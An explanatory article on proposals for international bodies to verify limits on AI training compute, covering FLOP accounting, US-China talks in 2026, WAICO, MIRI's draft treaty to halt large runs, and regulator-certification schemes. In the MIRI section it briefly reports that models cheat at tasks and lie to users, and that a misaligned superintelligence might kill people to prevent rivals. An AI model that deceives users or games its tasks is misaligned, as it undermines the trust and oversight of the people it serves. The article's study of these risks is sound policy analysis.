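# International bodies to verify limits on AI compute and training runs

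## What a verification body would do, and where diplomacy stands

An international verification body for AI compute is a proposed organisation that would check whether governments keep promises to limit or report the large computations that produce advanced AI models. "Compute" means the calculation that chips perform to train or run a model and, by extension, the chips themselves. Researchers have drafted several designs, in which the body would police a halt on large training runs, certify national regulators, or only check what governments declare. Critics doubt that governments should create one. No such body existed in early December 2026. The United States and China had begun to talk about AI risks, however, and 38 countries had signed an agreement to found a Chinese-sponsored AI organisation with other aims.

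The reasoning behind a verification body comes from arms control. A government that limits itself while a rival secretly continues loses ground, so it has little reason to accept limits unless it can check what the rival is doing.

### Training runs and compute

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on internal numbers called weights, of which there can be hundreds of billions or more. A training run sets these weights. For a language model, the developer's software starts with random weights. It takes a passage of text, predicts each next word or word fragment (a "token"), and measures the error. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The software repeats these steps over trillions of tokens. Later stages refine the model on examples of good answers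 or by rewarding success at tasks. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out work is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

Almost all of this work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI chip does thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. The weights and intermediate results of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers spread a run over thousands of chips. These chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them close together in data centres and connect them with very fast links.

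The usual measure of a run's size is its total FLOP, one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For the common type of language model, a simple rule gives a fair estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out the corrections. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens thus needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, of which a training run might use 40 per cent. At that rate, the run would take about 950 years on one H100 or five weeks on 10,000 of them.

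This total suits a treaty because it does not depend on how the developer arranges the work. Running 5,000 chips for ten weeks gives the same total as running 10,000 for five. An outsider can also calculate it from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed in use and the length of the run. An inspector's figure should then match the one calculated from the developer's description of its model.

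Governments worry about the capability of AI models, and compute serves as a proxy for it. Developers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute grows, provided that the model and its data grow together, and the most capable models have tended to come from very large runs. A regulator can estimate compute before a run starts, when there is no model to test. Compute also requires chips, buildings and power lines, which are all hard to hide. The European Union's AI Act already includes a compute threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission. Such a threshold becomes outdated as better methods get more capability from the same amount of compute.

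### Four kinds of commitment

Governments could promise quite different things about compute, and each promise would give inspectors a different job.

To verify a ban on training runs above a compute threshold, the body would have to establish that no such run had taken place. It would have to know of every group of chips large enough for one, including hidden ones, and be able to tell whether the chips at known sites were training a model or doing permitted work such as inference. The agreement would also have to count the total FLOP across successive stages of training and across sites. Otherwise, a developer could train to just below the threshold, save the weights and start again from there, or split a run among several sites.

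To verify a cap on chips, inspectors would count the covered chips (the kinds the agreement applies to), follow them from factory to data centre, and check that no party held more than its allowance. They would not need to know what the chips were computing. But a cap limits only how fast a party can train, so a developer could still complete a large run by taking longer. At the speeds given above, 10,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, roughly ten times the example run. The agreement would also need an exchange rate between chip models. Otherwise a party could swap old chips for new ones and gain capacity while its count stayed the same.

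Under a duty to declare, a party may carry out a large run only if it declares it. The party files a formal declaration of where and when the run takes place, which chips it uses, and how much FLOP it requires. The body checks whether the declaration is accurate, for instance by comparing it with the number of chips on site and the electricity they drew. It also checks whether the party has left any runs out, which again means looking for hidden sites. Parties have less reason to hide runs than under a ban, though, because they may continue the runs they declare.

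The last of the four is a duty to follow safety rules during a run. A developer might have to test the model at set points, stop if it shows a specified dangerous skill, and guard the weights against theft. Compute only determines which runs the rules cover, so inspectors would learn almost nothing about compliance by counting chips. They would need test results, security arrangements and records of decisions, and might have to run their own tests, which would bring them close to a company's trade secrets. They would also have to judge whether the testing was good enough, which is less clear-cut than counting chips.

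An agreement could combine these commitments, for example by banning runs above a high threshold and requiring declarations above a lower one.

### The tasks and powers of a body

Suppose a government declares a data centre with 20,000 covered chips and states that it uses them only for inference. Monitoring follows this declaration. Inspectors count the chips and read the electricity meters, while other governments watch from outside with satellites and intelligence, which diplomats call national technical means. If the pattern of use looks more like training, someone has to judge whether it was training, whether the operator has an innocent explanation, and whether the evidence amounts to a violation. This judgement is the last step of verification. Enforcement is what the parties then do about the violation, such as demanding that the run stop, imposing sanctions, cutting off chip supplies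 or leaving the agreement. A body could verify well without having any power to enforce the agreement.

Proposed bodies differ mainly in their mandate, access rights and technical authority. The mandate sets which questions a body may investigate. A body that may only check declarations, for example, has no authority to investigate a rumour of a secret training run. Access rights determine where inspectors may go, how much notice they must give, and which machines, records and measurements they may see. Even a broad mandate achieves little if inspectors may visit only the rooms their hosts choose. Technical authority lets the body's own experts decide, without a vote of governments, technical matters such as how to add up FLOP across stages, which new chips are covered, or when a discrepancy is large enough to report. These experts would form the technical secretariat, the permanent staff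 that works under the direction of the member governments.

Countries can also verify limits without an international organisation. Under New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, each country sent inspectors to the other's bases. A bilateral arrangement needs only two countries to agree and keeps sensitive findings between their governments, which has some appeal when the United States and China lead the field in AI. However, it does not cover chips in third countries, and there is no third party to consult when the two sides interpret the same evidence differently. A multilateral body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, would have its own staff and could inform members that have no satellites. It would take longer to negotiate, and its members would have to agree on how much they may learn about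 each other's secrets.

### Talks between the United States and China

As of late November 2026, no agreement between the United States and China gave anyone the right to check chips or training runs. Delegations from the two countries held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, the countries agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The defence-policy outlet War on the Rocks (2026) sees an echo of that agreement in China's September 2026 statement that AI must stay under human control.

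The agreements of September 2026 grew out of trade diplomacy. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that US and Chinese teams discussed AI during their economic consultations. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, US officials proposed a dialogue in which the two governments would notify each other of AI-related security incidents. At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping approved a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular exchange of views. The White House calls the exchange the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was to meet by November.

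War on the Rocks points out that neither arrangement includes any means of verification or enforcement, and prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. Trump ruled out going further, telling reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He added that a country with a lead of a year or more does not open its work to the other side. This second remark weighs more heavily against a verification body, because inspection would require countries to open their work to others.

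The incident channel was still largely undefined two months later. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that in mid-November the channel was not yet working and the governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. The channel would carry only what a government chose to report, even once it was working.

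In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described what Washington wanted from the dialogue. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to keep the technology subject to human judgement, with "no illusions" about their differences, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods might one day help inspectors check safety rules during a run, but sharing them is much less than giving each other access to models or data centres.

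When the United States restricts compute, it does so without China's consent. On 16 November the US government announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. The United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, had just signed a declaration committing them to act together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Controls like these give the United States a reason to track chips but give China no reason to help.

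Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese account carried by Global Times (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that it was still unclear after the meeting what the incident channel would cover and how it would work. Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that draw on AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An inspector would therefore have no text to check conduct against.

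In his APEC speech, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. In the fuller version that Interfax-Ukraine published, he added that the United States would not let it happen. He had been milder earlier that month, when he told CBS News "I don't mind guardrails" so long as they did not push the United States into second place. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reprinted that remark. His statements leave more room for a bilateral arrangement than for a world body, but not much for either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in comments that The Straits Times published before the Shenzhen meeting.

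It is uncertain whether the exchange due by November took place. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet. The ministry gave no date and referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* on the financial news site 华尔街见闻. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, later reported that both governments had confirmed a session for 27 November, to follow a first one under He and Bessent in September, but it named no source for the date.

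### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China also proposed a multilateral organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. Xi promoted the plan at that year's APEC summit as a way to set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". By then the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in its summit coverage.

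Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that 29 countries signed, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. The number of founding members later rose to 38. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to the Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify, according to *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* in the Italian newspaper La Verità. It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*,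 on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November as the date on which both the agreement and Russia's decree accepting it take effect.

WAICO's functions have little to do with limits on compute. RCC, a communications organisation of post-Soviet states, lists the main ones as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. Other tasks include joint research and helping countries use AI in industry and medicine, but not verifying chips or training runs. Common standards might one day help inspectors, but WAICO's founders want to give more countries access to AI, and Xi used the launch to criticise American limits on chip exports.

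## The case for a body that enforces a halt on large training runs

The talks between Washington and Beijing are a long way from stopping any training run. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, want governments to stop all the largest ones. In November 2025 they published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles and the reasons for each. The treaty would forbid anyone to build artificial superintelligence, perhaps for decades, and would create a body to check that nobody does. The paper defines artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The researchers offer the draft as an example for negotiators to work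 from, and they describe many of its numbers as guesses.

### Why a halt, and why inspectors

Nobody can yet tell from a model's weights what goals it has or how it will behave in a new situation. Making a model's goals match what people intend is called alignment, and Scher and colleagues believe that developers are not on course to solve it before they build superintelligence. As evidence, they cite easier problems that remain unsolved. Users can still talk models into breaking their rules, and models sometimes cheat at tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill everyone, either to stop people from building rivals to it or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

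The paper does not defend this forecast in full, but the case for a halt does not require certainty. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent. Nuclear regulators demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. By that standard, even a 10 per cent risk justifies a halt. A government that considered the danger much smaller would have less reason to accept the drawbacks of a halt, although Scher and colleagues think it might still support one to prevent mass unemployment or the misuse of AI.

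They reject milder measures because too much is unknown. Licensing would require regulators to recognise a safe design for superintelligence, which nobody can do. Governments could safely wait for clearer signs of danger only if someone could predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once such a model existed, they would have to control inference too, which requires more invasive monitoring than a ban on training. Chips would also spread to more places while governments waited. The proposal's authors accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also end before researchers had solved alignment. They suggest lifting the halt only after researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broadly agree that their methods work.

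A country that stopped alone would gain little. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the United States in about six months. If both countries stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. The halt therefore has to cover the whole world and work between governments that distrust each other. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume the other is hiding chips, so most of the draft deals with how each could check the other.

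### The Executive Council and its technical body

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. It would set policy and the budget, appoint the head of the technical body and approve inspections of suspected sites. The Council would act only by consensus, so either country could block a decision. Scher and colleagues give the two countries this control because both lead in AI and because a small council can change the rules more easily. Other governments could join the agreement, and the Council could invite them to its discussions or eventually admit them as members. Until then they would have little say, since the Council could amend the treaty without their consent.

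The permanent experts would work in the Coalition Technical Body. Separate divisions would track chips and chip factories, check what chips are computing, oversee research, collect information, and test models. Two more would handle administration and legal matters. A Director-General would lead the body for a four-year term, renewable once, unless the Council recalled them. In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that the rules cover, or the limits on research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

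The United States and China would also use their own intelligence agencies to check compliance. The technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned. No other member would have an equal right to this information.

### What each size of training run requires

The draft sorts training runs by their total FLOP:

| Size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
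| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer needs approval in advance and accepts monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Large developers already exceed these limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and the example run in the previous section would use twelve times the compute at which the ban begins. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins and because they wanted a margin in case training methods improve.

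People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had published the weights, so governments could not take them back. The separate limit on further training would stop developers from building much stronger models from these. But the definitions leave open whether several smaller runs on one model count towards a single total.

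The technical body could make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. The Council could veto these exceptions.

### A data centre under the regime

Suppose Brazil has joined the agreement and a cloud company there owns a data centre with 12,000 H100 chips. The rules would cover it because they apply to any connected group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. They would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a banned run on unregistered hardware would be impractically slow.

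Brazil has 120 days after the agreement takes effect to register the site. It must state the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available and how they are connected, and update the entry every 90 days. The company keeps its chips and can leave them where they are if inspectors can secure and monitor the building. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move their chips to shared facilities and use them remotely. The commentary allows more time for this than the treaty text does, and its timetable doesn't cover the smallest clusters until the second year.

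After registration, Brazil would have to give 14 days' notice before the company moved any chips, and the technical body would have to approve the move. A broken chip would still count until the body had certified its destruction. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a registered site, and any AI chip factory they could not monitor would have to stop production.

Inspectors at the data centre check how the company uses its chips. They may work on site, install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. They may also restrict the speed of the links between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster links than inference. If these measures do not give enough assurance, the company must switch the chips off. A mistake could be serious at a site of this size, since 12,000 H100s could perform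 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day.

The company now wants to train a translation model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Brazil reports the run in advance and gives the technical body supervised access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors visit the site and check that the company uses only training methods from an approved list. Inspectors from either country can refuse permission or demand changes, so the company needs the consent of two foreign governments. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

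A dispute begins when a technician anonymously tells the technical body that the company has 3,000 more chips in an unregistered warehouse. The draft bars employers and governments from retaliating against whistleblowers and voids any contract that would keep them silent. Members must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. The technical body passes the report to Washington and Beijing, and the US government asks Brazil for an explanation. Brazil must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. It replies that the warehouse contains ordinary web servers.

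The United States is not convinced and asks for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another member's request. The Council decides by consensus, so China has to agree, but Brazil has no vote. Brazil must open the warehouse within 24 hours of the Council's approval, and officials may inspect people and vehicles leaving before then. Brazil and the United States must both accept the inspectors. If the inspectors find the chips, the Council can order more monitoring, require Brazil to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

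The company might have finished a banned run by then, since 3,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines because AI changes quickly, and they think even five days may be too long to wait for an answer.

If the warehouse were in China, China could veto the inspection, and the United States would have to rely on its own intelligence. The United States could likewise veto an inspection of a warehouse in Texas. The draft therefore gives inspectors the least power over hidden sites in the two countries whose mistrust it is meant to overcome.

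### Limits on research

Better training methods would steadily weaken a cap on FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve as much as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP does today. After about two and a half years, inspectors would have to look for single H100s instead of clusters of 16. A single invention can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. The transformer, the 2017 design behind current language models, cut it about sevenfold.

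The draft therefore restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Members would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, could continue.

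Each government would set up an agency to inform researchers of the rules and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked in restricted fields. The technical body could track where these people worked and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. The wider field includes about 70,000 people at the main AI conferences and millions more with basic technical knowledge.

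Critics of such intrusion can object that governments would be policing ideas as well as machines. Scientists could face punishment for publishing a more efficient algorithm, and officials would have to judge whether it brought superintelligence "materially" closer, which is hard to know in advance. A repressive government could also use a system for tracking researchers against its opponents. The main American precedent is legally doubtful. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it, even in private work, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates the right to free speech.

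Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that a halt cannot last without such restrictions. As training came to need less compute, governments would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They also suggest narrow powers, joint control by several countries and transparency to prevent abuse.

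If the threefold estimate is roughly right, a fixed cap on FLOP would soon lose its effect, but the reply does not show that governments could enforce the limits on research. The authors admit that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on a new kind of AI without attracting attention. Their answer on authoritarianism applies only if someone can control a superintelligence, and they do not expect developers to learn how in time.

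### States that stay outside

Members could trade AI chips with one another under supervision. The technical body would normally refuse sales of these chips, and of the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. Those countries could still rent computing power in monitored data centres abroad. Scher and colleagues hope that access to chips will persuade most governments to join, with economic sanctions for those that need more pressure. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

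If a country or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, any member could take the draft's Protective Actions, which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Members must normally try sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. They must explain publicly what they are attacking and why, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the threat has ended. They do not have to prove what the developer intended, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits aims at superintelligence.

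The Council would review each action but would not have to approve it beforehand. Since it decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves. Scher and colleagues argue that an open threat deters better than an implied one, and point out that states already act this way, citing the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but a country outside the agreement would have made no such promise and might retaliate.

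A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its covered chips and chip-making equipment. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving.

### Weaknesses that the authors acknowledge

Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warn that progress in AI could undermine it. Developers are finding ways to make models more capable by giving them more compute during inference, which a cap on training does not limit. A new kind of AI might need far fewer chips. Models able to do AI research themselves would cause the greatest difficulty, because inspectors could no longer treat inference as harmless and would have to examine what each model was working on. Scher and colleagues wrote that models did not obviously have this ability as of August 2025, but the scheme becomes harder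 to verify as models approach it. In a talk that month, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to distinguish harmless AI work from dangerous work.

The agreement would also leave most AI chips in existence, so a government that decided to break it openly could start a banned run before others had time to respond. If members destroyed the chips and closed the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues rejected this option because it would take away the benefits of existing AI and because they expect monitoring to work well enough.

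They list other drawbacks too. The world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would lose its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The draft also needs legal work. A closely related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, says "we are not well-versed in international law". It appears on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

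Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government has the political will for such an agreement. MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly, for instance after a crisis or a near miss, and that governments could build up to a halt in stages. The United States and China would start by renouncing certain uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would next open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that inspectors could verify. The new incident channel resembles the proposed secure channels, but the two governments have not announced any arrangement to notify each other of training runs.

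## The case for an agency that certifies national regulators

MIRI's design would send American and Chinese inspectors into data centres around the world. A less intrusive design would leave each government to inspect its own companies. An international agency would check whether the government's regulator does this properly, and countries that fail would lose trade. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, called this jurisdictional certification, because the agency would certify a jurisdiction (usually a country) rather than a company or model.

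### The aviation model

Trager and colleagues took the idea largely from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports, and publishes the results. It has no power to ground a plane, but national authorities can impose penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related rules, so a country that wants its airlines to reach the largest markets needs a competent regulator. Similarly, ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that neglect international shipping standards.

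For AI, the certifier would be a new International AI Organization. It would agree on standards with national regulators, then assess whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. Participating countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions AI chips.

*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a basic and a strong form that these trade rules could take. In the basic form, each participating country decides for itself whether to restrict trade. In the strong form, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can receive a certificate. Sanctions usually fail when too few governments agree to impose them. The strong form would make sanctions the default, so governments would have to act together to avoid imposing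 them.

The proposal covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues thought arms control would be too slow to wait for, and companies were doing most of the leading AI work. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion.

### Belfield's agency and the Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed closer supervision in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). His proposal starts with national rules for training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies would at first notify their government of such runs. Later they might need a regulator's approval before starting one, and data centres would report how customers used their chips.

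An International AI Agency would bring these national rules into line with one another and monitor compliance. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would also promote the technology and share its benefits, which would give countries without leading AI companies a reason to join. The agency would start by checking documents, and might compare a company's published safety policy with independent testers' findings. Remote checks on chips would follow, and eventually auditors might visit the largest data centres to check a random sample of chips for tampering. Belfield's agency would therefore check companies as well as regulators, though he regards this as a difference of degree from the 2023 proposal. He expects on-site inspection to take a long time to establish, since the IAEA's model inspection agreement came 13 years after its founding.

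The Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to comply, because its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Belfield modelled it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept IAEA safeguards. He estimates that the agreement would affect fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

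Suppose a Gulf state orders 100,000 AI chips. The agency examines the state's regulator and finds that the law is adequate but nobody on the staff can audit a data centre. The exporting countries hold back the order until the regulator has hired auditors and passed a second assessment. Each chip then enters a registry under a unique number, and sellers report every transfer. The last recorded holder is responsible for any chips that disappear. Later chips might also confirm their own location, or stop working without regular authorisation from outside.

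Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. He cites the general hostility between the United States and China, China's objection to export controls, and American fears of espionage. An agency with that membership could maintain standards among allies, but it could not verify an agreement between the United States and China.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

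In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier plans and recommended a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which they insisted must include both powers. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight, and governments would have to pause any model that posed an unacceptable risk. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

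Scholefield and colleagues give no figure for the threshold. The thresholds in the plans they reviewed ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and Trager and colleagues had suggested 10²⁴, the level at which MIRI's ban would begin. The new treaty would leave the choice to a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up since 2023 to test advanced models. The institutes would also decide how to count FLOP and when to revise the threshold.

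Institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, and could examine its internal workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors could check whether the developer protected its weights from theft, managed risks properly and had a workforce that took safety seriously. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. National governments would enforce the rules, but Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

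The institutes would have to accept one another's results, because each might have the security clearance to closely examine only its own country's models. China and the United States would then each rely on the other's institute to judge the other's models. The proposal names no separate body to audit the institutes, as the certifier proposed by Trager and colleagues would.

The tests are also unreliable. A small change in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and nobody can list in advance every dangerous ability worth testing for. The UK institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet serve as a "certification" that a system is safe. Under the treaty, developers would have to convince an institute that the risk was acceptable. Depending on how cautious it was, an institute might approve almost anything or never be convinced.

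### Reasons to prefer certification

Under certification, companies would show their secrets only to their own government. This matters because states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology, and because American drug companies, seeking to protect trade secrets, lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Foreign officials would examine the national regulator's laws, staff and procedures. They might need to see some of its case files to judge its work, but they would not need model weights.

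A national regulator can also have authority that an international body lacks. Its legislature can empower it to demand records, fine a company or halt a run, and its courts can enforce the order the same day. In the Brazilian warehouse dispute described in the previous section, two foreign governments had to agree before anyone could enter the building. The certifier may not need a treaty, since countries can adopt the trade rules in their own laws. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could start with whatever standards they already agree on.

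Trade is the main inducement to join. Trager and colleagues support using it by citing a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most international treaties had failed to achieve their aims. Scholefield and colleagues summarise the study as showing that treaties worked better when they concerned trade or finance and contained enforcement mechanisms. That finding is encouraging, but a treaty about trade differs from a safety agreement that uses trade as a punishment. Aviation is a better precedent because its penalty serves safety. The penalty works partly because a plane has to land somewhere, whereas software can cross a border unseen.

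### What an agency could certify in late 2026

Trager and colleagues assumed in 2023 that the leading AI countries would soon license developers or do something similar. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has done so. Both have technical bodies that test models but are not regulators. China has regulators with legal powers but designed them mainly for other purposes.

| | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | UK AI Security Institute | Chinese agencies |
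|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers | None; tests by agreement | None; tests by agreement | Can require assessment before public launch, and inspect |
| Budget | $10 million from Congress for 2024 | About £66 million a year as of 2025 | No single published figure |
| Technical staff | Dozens as of 2025 | More than 100 as of 2025 | Spread over several ministries and institutes |

The American centre, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST develops measurements and standards and does not regulate companies. A 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Belfield based the first step of his plan on that requirement. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A California law in force since January 2026 makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious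 incidents, but it gives officials no right to inspect a run in progress. An American company decides who may inspect its training runs unless investigators obtain a subpoena or court order.

The British institute is the best-equipped of these testing bodies, with more money and technical staff than the others, but it also depends on companies inviting it to test their models. Most of those companies are American, so even a new British law would give it limited reach over their training runs.

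In China, the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, has the clearest powers. Rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment and registration before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. Officials can inspect the company, which must explain its training data and how its algorithms work. The rules do not cover models that a company keeps from the public, so they give officials no specific right to examine a training run before launch. The assessments also focus more on banned content than on dangerous abilities. The industry, science and policing ministries share the oversight, and Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found the functions of a safety institute divided among five Chinese institutions. The Chinese state could probably demand access to any training run under its wider powers over companies,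 but a foreign auditor would struggle to tell when it had.

The European Union comes closest to having a regulator that an agency could certify. Its AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models, including their source code, and the European Commission can fine developers. But most of the largest training runs take place outside the EU.

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a legal right to inspect training runs, so the new agency would have to fail both if it required one. Without that requirement, China would learn little about American runs from the agency's certificate. Trager and colleagues expect access to markets to push countries into building proper regulators, and their agency could monitor companies on behalf of governments that lack the expertise. These benefits might well persuade a small country that wants to buy chips, but they are less likely to persuade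 the United States, which already controls much of the chip supply.

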